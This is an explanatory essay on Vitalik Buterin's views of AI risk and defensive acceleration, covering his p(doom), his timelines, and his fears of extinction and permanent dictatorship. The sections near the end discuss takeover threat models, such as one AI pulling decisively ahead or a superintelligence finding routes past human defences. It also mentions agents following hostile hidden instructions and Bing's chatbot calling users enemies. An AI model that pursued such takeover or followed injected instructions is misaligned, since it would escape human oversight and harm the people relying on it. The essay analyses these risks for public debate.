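# Vitalik Buterin on AI risk and d/acc: his interviews, talks and posts

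## Who Buterin is, what d/acc means, and where he has spoken about AI

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-born Canadian programmer who co-founded Bitcoin Magazine as a teenager. In 2013 he proposed Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with nobody in charge) that can also run programs. Ethereum's market value was about $450 billion when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Buterin, who does not run an AI company, brings to AI risk a decade of experience designing systems that have to keep working while some of their users attack them.

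Buterin's views on AI appeal to people on both sides of a split in the technology world. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible, while others think AI may kill everyone and want to slow it down. Wiblin told Buterin that his 2023 essay on the subject might be the only thing ever retweeted approvingly by both Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that campaigns about extinction. Buterin's explanation was that he takes seriously both the risk that AI kills everybody and the risk that a body set up to prevent this becomes a world dictatorship with no way out. Such a dictatorship is what many accelerationists fear most.

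That is probably right, but the 2023 essay was also easy to approve of, because it mostly asks people to build more of certain things, and few people in technology object to building. Bitcoinist reported that Buterin's follow-up, published in January 2025, also called for liability rules and regulatory safeguards, which give accelerationists more to dislike. Still, some of the interest has led to funding. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator whose co-founder Matt Clifford also co-led the first AI Safety Summit, opened a programme for defensive technology after the essay. The programme pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

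### "My techno-optimism"

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* appeared on 27 November 2023, a month after Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto" and in the same month as the boardroom dispute at OpenAI. He first argues that technology has done so much good that even a ten-year delay would do great harm. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the world wars and the Spanish flu are only dents in the curve. He then makes an exception for AI, which might end humanity or put power permanently into a few hands, and proposes to speed up the technologies that protect people from physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. Near the end he considers whether humans might merge with AI. The essay opens with three drawings that illustrate different outlooks, which he described to Wiblin as versions of an internet meme in which a boy stands on a road. In the accelerationist's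 drawing, a bear chases the boy along a single road to a bright castle, so slowing down means death. In the pessimist's there is no bear, the bright castle lies beside or behind the boy, and the road ahead leads to a dark castle under a thunderstorm. In Buterin's own version there is a bear and the road forks, with one branch leading to each kind of castle, so the boy has to keep moving but also watch where he is going.

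The third drawing, unlike the others, depends on two assumptions. People must be able to choose a road, and they must be able to tell which road is which before taking it. Buterin argues for the first when he writes that "maximize profit" will not find the good directions by itself, so people have to pick them deliberately. He and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, later publicly debated whether anyone can steer technology in this way. The second assumption deserves more attention than it gets, since many tools protect one person and threaten another.

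### The vocabulary

Buterin calls his programme d/acc. In a heading in the essay, he expands the "d" as defensive, decentralisation or differential. He soon added "democratic", and by January 2025 the full expansion was "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". "Defensive" describes what to build. "Differential" means that protective technology should arrive before the dangers it protects against, whatever the overall pace. "Decentralized" and "democratic" limit the means, because the protection should not come from a single authority that everyone has to trust.

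These demands can conflict. A government that watched every biology laboratory on earth would be defensive but centralised. Buterin answers that a world that favours defence also helps democratic government to thrive. If a town can protect itself easily, it has less need of a strong protector and less to fear from a strong neighbour. d/acc depends heavily on this generalisation about politics, because where it fails, people have to choose between defence and decentralisation.

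It also explains why the offence-defence balance matters so much to him. This balance describes whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to protect, and a world is defence-dominant when protecting is easier. Encryption is the standard example of a technology that favours defenders. A phone can scramble a message in a fraction of a second, but an eavesdropper without the key could work for centuries and still not read it. But the balance can shift. In October 2026 Buterin warned that AI might weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private messages, according to Ishtiaque's *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (2026).

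Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Buterin uses these terms more loosely. He told Wiblin that future historians would probably date the start of a "roughly-human-level-AI era" to 2022 or 2023, because chatbots could by then pass for people in conversation. Two years later he still treated AGI as a future development, saying that reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four, according to Coinlive.

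A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably terrible outcome. Buterin has put his at about 10%. That figure is imprecise because Wiblin asked him about "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction" without specifying how bad an outcome short of extinction had to be to count, or by when it had to happen, so people who give the same figure may still disagree widely about AI risk.

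### Podcasts and debates

Buterin discussed the essay on the crypto podcast Bankless in December 2023. Sina Habibian interviewed him for *Vitalik Buterin*, an episode of Into the Bytecode dated 9 February 2024. They discussed AIs as traders in prediction markets, brain-computer interfaces and the timing of the "singularity", the point at which AI starts to improve faster than people can follow.

The 80,000 Hours interview is Buterin's fullest statement of his views in conversation. It came out in July 2024, but he treats March 2024 as the present, so his forecasts date from that spring.

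In August 2025 he went on Doom Debates, whose host, Liron Shapira, argues that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. According to later show notes, reproduced by Play Podcasts, his episode will "resonate" with the aims of a grant programme for preventing concentrations of authority. In March 2026 he accepted an invitation from the opposite side and debated Verdon, who runs the computing company Extropic and posts as Beff Jezos, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. a16z crypto is the crypto arm of Andreessen's investment firm. Its chief technology officer, Eddy Lazzarin, and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, also took part. Lazzarin was hardly neutral, since he has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The debate runs for more than an hour and a half, and the chapter on whether to slow AI down takes about eight minutes. The parent firm,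 a16z, reposted the debate on its main podcast on 9 April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

### The d/acc days

The first d/acc day took place in Bangkok in November 2024, inside Devcon, the Ethereum community's main conference. Buterin organised it with Vincent Weisser and two others whom Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists only as Tim and Juan. It was a "community-led session", which in practice meant that the organisers had a room for the day and anyone with a conference ticket could walk in. They set seven themes:

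- d/acc in general
- crypto as a security technology
- public epistemics (how a society works out what is true) and social technologies
- biological defence and pandemic prevention
- neurotechnology and longevity
- physical resilience
- decentralised AI

The advertised speakers included Jay Baxter of Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts, and Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI. Buterin opened the day with a talk of just under ten minutes, *The d/acc Vision* (2024). At the end, he spent half an hour on a panel with two economists, Hanson and Dourado (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024).

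San Francisco and Taipei also had d/acc days in 2025. In Taipei, the organising group, d/acc Day, gave most speakers 15 minutes. Buterin spoke first, followed by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, with Gisele Chou, and he returned for the final panel. The next d/acc day was in Buenos Aires on 19 November 2025, alongside Devconnect, an Ethereum gathering that drew 16,000 people according to DL News' *Dispatch from Devconnect*. The published programme (d/acc Day, 2025) consists mainly of short "lightning" talks. Most of the morning was about secure chips and cryptography, and the afternoon covered long COVID, clean air, food waste and innovation policy in Bhutan. Buterin gave the opening talk, "What the d/acc?!", and moderated a panel on why it is hard to build hardware in the open.

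The d/acc days in Bangkok and Buenos Aires covered less of Buterin's thinking about AI than their name suggests. AI was one of seven themes in Bangkok, and none of the 26 items on the Buenos Aires programme has AI in its title. This fits d/acc, in which the response to a dangerous AI consists largely of air filters, vaccines and trustworthy chips. Most of the speakers were therefore working on problems that would exist without AI, and their presence is weak evidence that they share Buterin's view of it.

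### What he said in 2026

Buterin's 2026 talks deal more with AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, than with extinction. In *From Decentralized AI to CROPS AI*, a talk at the ETHMumbai conference in March, Buterin (2026) argued that AI tools should be censorship-resistant, open-source, private and secure, since people are growing used to giving them access to everything. In Singapore in the autumn, according to FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he called AI both the biggest opportunity and the biggest risk, and predicted that people would soon ask an agent to handle their transactions instead of opening apps. The agent might misread what its owner wants, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a text it reads. He expects people to worry about the hardware eventually, and has changed the crypto saying "not your keys, not your coins" to "not your silicon, not your keys", because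 a secret key is only as safe as the chip that holds it.

Devcon was held in Mumbai in the first week of November and lists Buterin among its speakers. On 3 November he also answered questions by video link for a satellite event in Hong Kong. He said that attackers increasingly use AI to find flaws in financial software and that frightened users might pull their money out altogether (ETHTAO, *以太坊的未来、安全与 AI*, 2026). He also saw benefits, telling the news site Moneycontrol the next day that AI could shorten the work on Ethereum's next big upgrade, which might have taken 20 years by the standards of five years earlier. He also said that formal verification, a computer-checked proof that software meets its specification, could help developers judge whether code is safe (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work*, 2026).

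Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* on 9 November that Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. By the start of December, he had written an essay opposing a plan, discussed by the blogger Scott Alexander, for one supposedly safe company to take a decisive lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarised the essay.

| Date | Occasion | Host and format | Chief AI subject | Record |
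|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Bankless | Podcast interview | The new essay | Recording |
| 9 February 2024 | Into the Bytecode | Sina Habibian, podcast interview | Timing of the singularity | Recording, chapter list |
| July 2024 | 80,000 Hours | Rob Wiblin, filmed interview | d/acc and the risk of catastrophe | Full transcript |
| November 2024 | d/acc day, Devcon, Bangkok | Opening talk and closing panel | Balancing progress and protection | Recordings |
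| 2025 | d/acc day, Taipei | Opening talk and closing panel | Technology without concentrated power | Programme |
| August 2025 | Doom Debates | Liron Shapira, debate | d/acc as an answer to superintelligence | Recording |
| 19 November 2025 | d/acc day, Buenos Aires | Opening talk, hardware panel | Defensive technology in general | Programme |
| March 2026 | ETHMumbai | 11-minute talk | Private and open AI tools | Recording, written summary |
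| March 2026 | a16z crypto | Debate with Guillaume Verdon | How fast AI should go | Recording, chapter list, press reports |
| 9 April 2026 | The a16z Show | Repeat of the same debate | As above | Recording |
| October 2026 | Singapore | Speech | Agents and security | Full text in Chinese |
| 3 November 2026 | Devcon satellite, Hong Kong | Questions by video link | AI-aided attacks, agents | Edited text in Chinese |
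| 4 November 2026 | Moneycontrol, Mumbai | Press interview | AI and formal verification | Press report |

The 80,000 Hours transcript is the best source for Buterin's exact words. The two Chinese texts are good sources for the substance of what he said, but less so for his wording. The programmes from Taipei and Buenos Aires list names and times but include none of his arguments.

### Social media

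On X, Buterin mostly responds to other people. On 9 February 2026 he returned to his older post on where Ethereum and AI might meet. Coinspeaker (2026) read the new post as a warning against "unchecked speed" towards AGI. Ten days later he told a developer who was promoting a self-directed AI agent, "Bro, this is wrong". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his complaint about "feedback distance", roughly how far an AI gets before a person checks and corrects its work. He wrote that a longer distance produces junk today, and he thought it a bad direction for the world in general.

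Very little about AI can be found on his account on Farcaster, a decentralised social network. The one clear item is a poll from November 2023, which he also ran on two other platforms, and it does not mention AI by name. He asked whether, if a technology were too dangerous to leave open to everyone, people would prefer that one party monopolise it or that the whole world wait ten years. Large majorities chose to wait for each of the three monopolists he proposed. This surprised him, and in the essay he worried that people had begun to forget the downsides of waiting.

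## How likely he thinks catastrophe is, and how it could happen

### His p(doom), and why he lowered it

In November 2023, on the day *My techno-optimism* came out, Buterin posted on X that his p(doom) was about 10%. When 80,000 Hours asked the next spring, he said "maybe 9%, maybe 8%". Nobody can estimate this probability to the nearest percentage point, so his reasons for the change matter more than its size.

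Buterin came to give less weight to futures in which everything goes wrong within five years, mainly because AI had improved less than he expected. He thought it had made a bigger leap between March 2022 and March 2023 than in the year that followed. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was telling people "You are an enemy of mine and of Bing", and many of them found AI frightening for the first time. A year later he saw steady progress but no comparable shock. He was also glad that the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, though he thought the subject had become badly polarised.

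He gave two explanations for the slowdown. The first was that developers had learned that it is worth spending a billion dollars to train a model rather than a hundred, and they could learn that only once. Wiblin objected that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford, and Buterin granted that spending might one day reach a trillion. The second was that engineers who had heard the arguments about AI risk might be holding back, and that GPT-4.5 might otherwise already have been out. Buterin saw some signs of this but said he was not convinced.

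The slowdown did not last. In his 28 November essay *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI of 2026, which is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Nine days earlier, the blogger Zvi (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

His point about money has held up better. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress looks exponential only because investment keeps growing, and that the effect disappears after controlling for the amount invested. This claim helps wolajacy's case against a pause, since it implies that a pause would be hard to recover from. But if the claim is right, Buterin correctly identified what was driving AI and misjudged how much of the increase was still to come. Even if the leap happens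 only once, that is no reason to expect little change during the several more years it takes to finish.

AI companies now talk about caution far more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading developers to slow how fast they improve their models. Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly co-signed, Demis Hassabis did so more warily, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel thought the call dubious. By mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models. Buterin no longer sounds reassured either. He wrote in the November essay that if you think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years, it is natural to ask whether the people who share that belief and build it anyway are in a death cult.

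The slowdown has ended, and the two explanations that gave reason to think it might last now look weaker. By his own reasoning, his estimate should have gone back up to at least 10%.

### When he expects it

In the Into the Bytecode transcript *Vitalik Buterin on making sense in a changing world*, Sina (2024) asked Buterin when the singularity would come. He gave a 95% confidence interval of 2030 to 2200, with a median around 2060 or in the late 2050s. A year earlier his interval had started in 2027.

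The interval is so wide because he was combining several methods, and he said there were about 20 ways of looking at the problem, all with different answers. In one, he thought of training an AI as stirring a "computational soup" under pressure to produce what you want, and asked how much computation it would take to get something as clever as a human. He recalled an article with estimates from about 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁵ operations, based on one human lifetime of learning or on the whole of evolution. He put current AI at about 10²⁵ and thought 10⁴⁰ might be feasible near the end of the century, when fairly naive stirring might be enough. In another method, he compared today's AI with the AI of 20 years ago and asked how much longer similar improvement would take to get AI past humans at everything. That gave him a date before 2040, which he discounted because recent progress was fast partly because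 of a one-time jump in spending.

Buterin lowered his p(doom) partly because of the one-time jump, and he also gives it as his reason for not simply accepting a date before 2040. Anyone who now doubts that the jump was over by 2024 should move Buterin's median earlier too.

Talking to Wiblin soon afterwards, Buterin was less precise, and put some probability on five years, some on 50 and some on 500. In January 2025 he wrote that superintelligence could be as little as five years away, as Bitcoinist reported. The people he described in November 2026 think it might be less than three years away, which would be before the end of 2029 and before his 2024 interval begins. He does not say that he agrees with them, and he claims only "medium confidence" in anything in the essay. But he now treats their view as one of two main schools of thought, whereas he had earlier given it a probability of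 a few per cent at most (assuming that "singularity" and "superintelligence" mean roughly the same thing here).

### Why a middling risk is the hardest kind

Wiblin, whose own estimate is about 10% or slightly more, called this an almost "maximally inconvenient" number because it is unclear what to do when the chance of disaster is between 1% and 10%. The benefits of AI would justify going fast if the chance were one in a thousand, while carrying on would be crazy if it were one in two.

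Buterin agreed and compared it to COVID, which he called a terrible political challenge because it was a medium-bad medical one. He thinks nobody would have cared if COVID had been no worse than flu. If it had killed 45% of those infected, he thinks everyone would have agreed to close everything in January and February 2020, and humanity might have come together and beaten it. COVID was in between, so people argued about which of the two it resembled.

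The comparison is a good one, but AI risk is harder to settle because people with different guesses about COVID's death rate could check them against counted deaths, and there is no such count for extinctions. "Middling" is also an odd word for 8% when the harm is this large. If the whole 8% were a risk of extinction, the expected loss would be more than 600 million lives. The figure seems middling only to people who also expect enormous benefits, as Buterin does. He told Sina that he had about a 50% chance of living to a thousand, partly because a singularity might come soon.

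### Tool or species

The percentages depend on which past events AI is compared with, which Buterin calls its "reference class". One possible class is the inventions of the past 500 years, such as the printing press, which angered some people but turned out well. Another, much rarer, is a new species replacing one that is less intelligent or less powerful, often very unkindly. Buterin asks whether AI is the next big tool or "the alternative to man".

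Wiblin suggested that AI could be both. Buterin replied that it has been a tool so far, but that one has to extrapolate. People keep naming abilities that set humans apart, and AI keeps acquiring them, so fewer are left.

This doesn't show that AI would be a rival species, because a rival has aims of its own as well as abilities, and a machine could beat people at every test without wanting anything. His soup comparison is stronger. He points out that evolution also made humans by applying pressure to a soup for a very long time, so anyone who dismisses AI because of how it is made has to dismiss people too. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, while companies mostly select for usefulness. Similar processes can produce very different drives, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AI would compete with us.

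In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) sees AI as a tool. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told a machine-learning conference in July that AI is best understood as a normal technology unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. That is a large exception. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that self-improving AI could arise within two years and compares it to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head.

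Buterin took up the same disagreement on X on 11 July 2026, when he discussed *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the non-profit wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Buterin wrote that the plan and its detractors were "locked in to totally incompatible worldviews" about how fast AI is moving and how much it matters. He noted that in every *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence arrives by 2040 unless people make a "herculean effort" to stop it. The detractors call the plan naive about coordination and a threat to freedom, but he thought they didn't see their own assumptions as naive.

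*Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, summarises the rest of the post. Buterin said he did not know which view would prevail. He was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but worried about plans that would leave a few governments or large companies in control. Meanwhile, he favoured work that is useful in either case, such as cryptography and formal verification. He also proposed that the two sides agree beforehand on warning signs of serious risk, such as a severe economic crisis or large-scale security threats.

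Agreeing on warning signs is a sensible way to handle a clash of worldviews, because each side commits to something that could prove it wrong, but the warnings have to come before the disaster. The division into two camps is also a little too simple. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, calls it a proposal and not a prediction, so a reader can reject the plan while accepting the forecast behind it. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) objects mainly to the economics of *AI 2040*, and says the objection stands even for readers who accept the technological argument.

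In his November essay, Buterin described the two camps differently. RT had quoted or paraphrased him as saying the sceptics see AI as one more technology, but in the essay even the more moderate camp expects AI to be as big as the industrial revolution or the internet.

### Two dangers

In January 2025 Buterin described his two fears as the world being "destroyed" (extinction) or falling into "an irreversible trap" (a permanent world dictatorship).

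The dictatorship could start without superintelligence. Buterin told Wiblin that the Russian police let a protest happen, use cameras and facial recognition to work out who took part and who led it, and then knock on their doors at two in the morning, days or even months later. He believes the Russian army did much the same in the parts of Ukraine it occupied in 2022. He thinks either carrying on as now or nationalising AI could lead to this kind of control on a larger scale.

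He also denies that only libertarians worry about it. He thinks many people might accept their own government becoming dictator of the world, but far fewer would accept one picked at random from the major governments. In his view, this fear of other people's governments drives about half of geopolitics. Wiblin suggested that most people might agree that both dangers are real and disagree only about which is worse, and Buterin thought so too.

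Russia is good evidence that AI makes repression easier, but not that AI makes it permanent, because Russia still has powerful rivals abroad and its citizens can still leave. A dictatorship would be inescapable only if it had no rivals left, so the risk of one depends largely on whether rivals would survive.

### Why rival AIs may not keep each other in check

One hope is that if every country, company and person had a powerful AI, no single one could take over. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI". Naam (2026) defends a version of it in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, arguing that plural societies have lasted longer and treated people better. Naam puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different. Buterin accepts the history, and told Wiblin that any political theory from before superintelligence would imply that many AIs are better than one. But he worries that the balance would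 be unstable, because one AI could so easily get ahead. Whether one does depends on how AIs grow.

Buterin gave no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that two AIs start with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. In exponential growth, each improves at a rate proportional to its capability (dx/dt = x). In the faster kind, the rate is proportional to the square of its capability (dx/dt = x²), because a better AI is also better at making improvements. With this faster growth, an AI that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t.

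| Time | Exponential: leader and follower | Ratio | Faster than exponential: leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 and 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 and 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 and 1.65 | 1.2 | 3 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 and 2.23 | 1.2 | 30 and 5 | 6 |

In the faster case, the follower always reaches the leader's position one sixth of a time unit later. The delay stays the same, but the leader makes more and more progress during it.

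Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as nanotechnology or a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100. Whoever found it could use it to find all the other improvements first. If the leader's capability started at 1.2 and the follower's at 1, and capability rose in proportion to computing power, a discovery by the leader would make the gap 120 to 1. If the follower found it instead, the follower would be ahead by 100 to 1.2, so an early lead doesn't guarantee winning.

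These results depend on several assumptions. Exponential growth preserves the ratio only if both AIs grow at the same rate; if the leader's rate is slightly higher, the ratio widens. The table also leaves out the spread of ideas. If the follower copies the leader, and so gains an extra amount equal to a constant c times the gap between them, the ratio shrinks while the follower's capability is below c but widens once it is above c. Copying at a fixed rate therefore only delays the split. Copying would have to speed up along with everything else to prevent it.

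Followers could also combine. Two of them would have more capability than the leader at time 0.5, by 4 to 3, but at 0.8 they would have only 10 to the leader's 30. Capability can't keep growing as dx/dt = x² for long, since the leader's would become infinite at about 0.83. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would have to slow the growth, though perhaps not before the lead was decisive. A large lead also matters less if defending is much easier than attacking, which is what d/acc tries to bring about.

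Nobody knows how fast AI would grow. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year, given labs and factories. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under 50. Self-improvement would shorten the gap, but it could be much longer because inventors usually need many people tinkering with one level of technology before they can reach the next.

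The leading labs have stayed close together so far. In November 2026, as Zvi noted, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad capability index and was three points behind on another. This is only weak evidence against Buterin's worry, because the ratio in the table also hardly changes until late.

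## Defensive technology and merging with AI: how the remedy is meant to work

### Mountains and steppe

Buterin thinks that freedom depends partly on how hard people are to attack. His main example is Switzerland, which he described to 80,000 Hours as an almost utopian liberal country where nobody knows who the president is. Mountains helped it stay that way, including during the four years or so when the Nazis surrounded it. He also borrows a theory about maritime and continental powers from the historian Sarah Paine. The sea protects an island power such as the British Empire from its enemies, so it can safely trade, value freedom and be open to foreigners. People on the Mongolian steppe had nothing to hide behind and had to conquer or be conquered, which Buterin thinks produces the kinds of government that everyone calls dystopian.

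Where attacking is easy, a small group can't defend itself alone. It has to accept a strong ruler, who needs taxes, soldiers and obedience to protect it, and who has good reason to attack the neighbours before they attack first. If defending is easy instead, the group can refuse, so a ruler has to bargain with it, and waiting is less dangerous for everyone. Mountains make defence easier, but people can't put them around every town, so Buterin wants people to invent things that give the same protection.

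This is plausible, but the examples support it less clearly than they seem to. The sea protected Britain, which was fairly free at home, but it did not stop the British from conquering much of the world. Easy defence also helps whoever holds power locally, so a mountain valley can shelter a warlord as easily as a free village. The effect therefore depends largely on who does the defending. A technology that lets a household protect itself works the way Buterin hopes, but one that only a state can operate may keep the neighbours out without making its citizens any freer.

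### Defence in the physical world

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. In the world of atoms, he is wary of large-scale defence, which is what people usually mean by the word. He was impressed that Ukraine, without a navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But someone who starts making weapons because of Ukraine may find a year later that the war everyone is thinking about is in Gaza. He also doesn't trust any one country to stay both good and dominant.

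He is more enthusiastic about helping people survive when supplies fail. He says that broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a serious nuclear war, rather than fire and radiation, so villages that could make their own electricity, food and perhaps vaccines would save many lives. He calls this building "the Starlink of electricity", after the satellite internet service. A village with its own solar panels fits his argument better than Starlink, which is an odd model for a decentraliser because its users need fewer local cables but all depend on one company.

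The small-scale part is biodefence, which he explained to Wiblin by imagining the worst plague he could. It kills 45% of the people it infects, incubates for a long time and has an R0 of 18, meaning that each case infects 18 others when nobody is immune. Today it would reach every major city before anyone had a response. In Buterin's better world, people test sewage for unusual germs and search social media for sudden clusters of people saying they feel ill, which he thinks might have caught COVID a month earlier. Anyone can run these tools, so a government couldn't hide an outbreak. Filters and ultraviolet lamps clear the average particle from indoor air in a minute instead of an hour, which he guesses would cut R0 to nine or less. Laboratories go from sequencing the virus to making a vaccine within days. People give it to themselves as a nasal spray, and ideally every village has a printer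 that can make it.

His guess about filters may be too cautious, since clearing the air sixty times faster in a well-mixed room leaves about a sixtieth as much virus in it. But even an R0 of nine would be a catastrophe on its own. After five rounds of infection, one case would lead to about 59,000 new ones, compared with 1.9 million at an R0 of 18, and the outbreak would keep growing until about 89% of people were immune (1 − 1/9). The filters mostly slow the spread, so the plan works only if the vaccine arrives within days.

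Biodefence still fits the geography argument best. A filter protects the people in a room whether or not a ministry approves, and it makes every airborne attack less effective even if nobody knows who the attacker is. I worry less about the vaccines a village printer would make than about the printer itself, because equipment that turns a file into a vaccine could perhaps turn another file into something harmful. Somebody would have to control what it prints.

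Buterin says the neglected measures need "zero authoritarianism" and at most $5 billion from governments, which haven't provided it. Some of the money has come from a cryptocurrency windfall. In 2021 he gave the charity India COVID CryptoRelief a large amount of Shiba Inu, a dog-themed cryptocurrency he had received as a gift. He expected the charity to get at most $25 million for it, but it got $470 million. More than half went to COVID response and medical infrastructure in India, and another part went to Balvi, an effort that funds open-source work on masks, tests, clean air and long COVID. This did a lot for the field, but it depended on a bubble in dog-themed coins and would be hard to repeat.

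### Defence against lies

Buterin divides digital defence into cyberdefence, which covers cryptography and the prevention of hacking, and "info defence" against scams, fakes and misinformation. His favourite example of info defence is Community Notes, whose algorithm selects corrections to posts on X when people on both sides of the main political divides rate those corrections well. Anyone trying to get a false note published or a true one buried has to win over or impersonate people from opposing camps, which is harder than rallying people who already agree with them. No official decides what is true, and anyone can inspect the algorithm, but the company that owns X could still shut Community Notes down.

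People usually complain that notes arrive too late. Buterin told Sina about a 30-second deepfake of him promoting a fake crypto token giveaway, which had started spreading that morning. A note 12 hours later would not have helped people who had already fallen for it. He suggested letting people bet on whether a post will eventually get a note. Money would move from people who guess wrong to people who guess right, giving accurate guessers more influence over time, and a site could act on the odds long before the vote finishes.

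He expects many of the bettors to be AIs. That would make the market fast, but it would also conflict with the "democratic" in d/acc, because whoever had the best AI would gradually gain influence. The slow vote at the end limits the damage, as long as most of the voters are human.

### Cryptography as a test

Cryptography should be the easiest case for d/acc. In September 2026, Buterin rejected the idea that AI hacking means doom for cybersecurity and crypto (Singh, *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, 2026). He argued that AI can find holes in software but can also verify whole systems.

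Three weeks later he sounded more worried. In a post on 8 October, which Ishtiaque describes, he warned that AI-assisted mathematics might find unknown weaknesses in lattice-based cryptography. These methods hide secrets in a problem about grids with hundreds of dimensions, and they underlie ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. He told developers to prepare for problems in both conventional and quantum-resistant cryptography, and cryptocurrency owners not to rush to move their money into new wallets.

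These two claims are compatible, because AI could remove every bug from a wallet program and still break the cipher it relies on. Formal verification can show that the program is free of mistakes, but not that the underlying mathematical problem is hard to solve, because nobody has proved that for the cryptographic methods in use.

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other federal cybersecurity offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They didn't say which cryptography was affected. A day later NIST (2026), the US standards institute, wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Experts Geller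 interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and also advised moving quickly.

Buterin was right in October that AI would weaken some cryptography, but so far the weakness doesn't seem to be in the area he examined most closely. NIST is still confident in some standards, including ML-DSA. Suspicion has fallen mainly on elliptic curves, an older kind of mathematics that secures much of the internet and most cryptocurrencies.

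On 6 December Buterin wrote that the curve behind the signatures of Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, was "no longer comfortably safe" and that a nation state might be able to break it. Torpey reports in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* (2026) that he was relying on rumours from people who had been right before. The same day, the Ethereum Foundation warned about a different curve, BN254, and within about three hours users had withdrawn about $7.4 million from Tornado Cash, a privacy service that relies on it. Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, complained that the foundation had not specified an attack, a cost or a security level. No public evidence clearly connects BN254 with the AI companies' discoveries.

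How bad this is for d/acc depends on the kind of weakness. Defenders normally have the advantage because each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to their own. An attack on a system with 128 bits of security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Buterin estimates that BN254 has 78 bits, which Guillemet disputes. At 78 bits, an attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, or about a million billion times fewer. If an attack removes some bits, longer keys can restore them. If it makes the attacker's work grow as slowly as the defender's, no practical key is long enough, and people have to replace the method.

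EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reports that Buterin thinks complete breaks of cryptographic systems are unlikely, though some systems may need longer keys, which would slow them down. Ethereum's developers aren't counting on longer keys, but Torpey writes that they have spent five weeks reworking their plans to move to hash-based cryptography, which uses functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

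If they finish in time, cryptography will still favour defenders. But they can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, and the episode has been far from decentralised, since a few companies and agencies know what is wrong and everyone else, including Buterin, has to guess. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says that the NSA has already made the AI companies shut down their AI research on cryptography. Ordinary users can run the defence themselves but have to trust an authority to find out whether it still works, which is the kind of dependence d/acc is meant to avoid.

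### Could any of this stop a superintelligence?

Liron Shapira of Doom Debates thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, and to anyone who shares that view, air filters and better ciphers look irrelevant. Defenders have to block every route to catastrophe, because an attacker needs only one. If there were ten independent routes and people had a 95% chance of blocking each, they would have only about a 60% chance of blocking all ten. A superintelligence would also look for routes that nobody had listed. The December disclosures are a mild example, since AI found weaknesses in cryptography that people had trusted enough to use.

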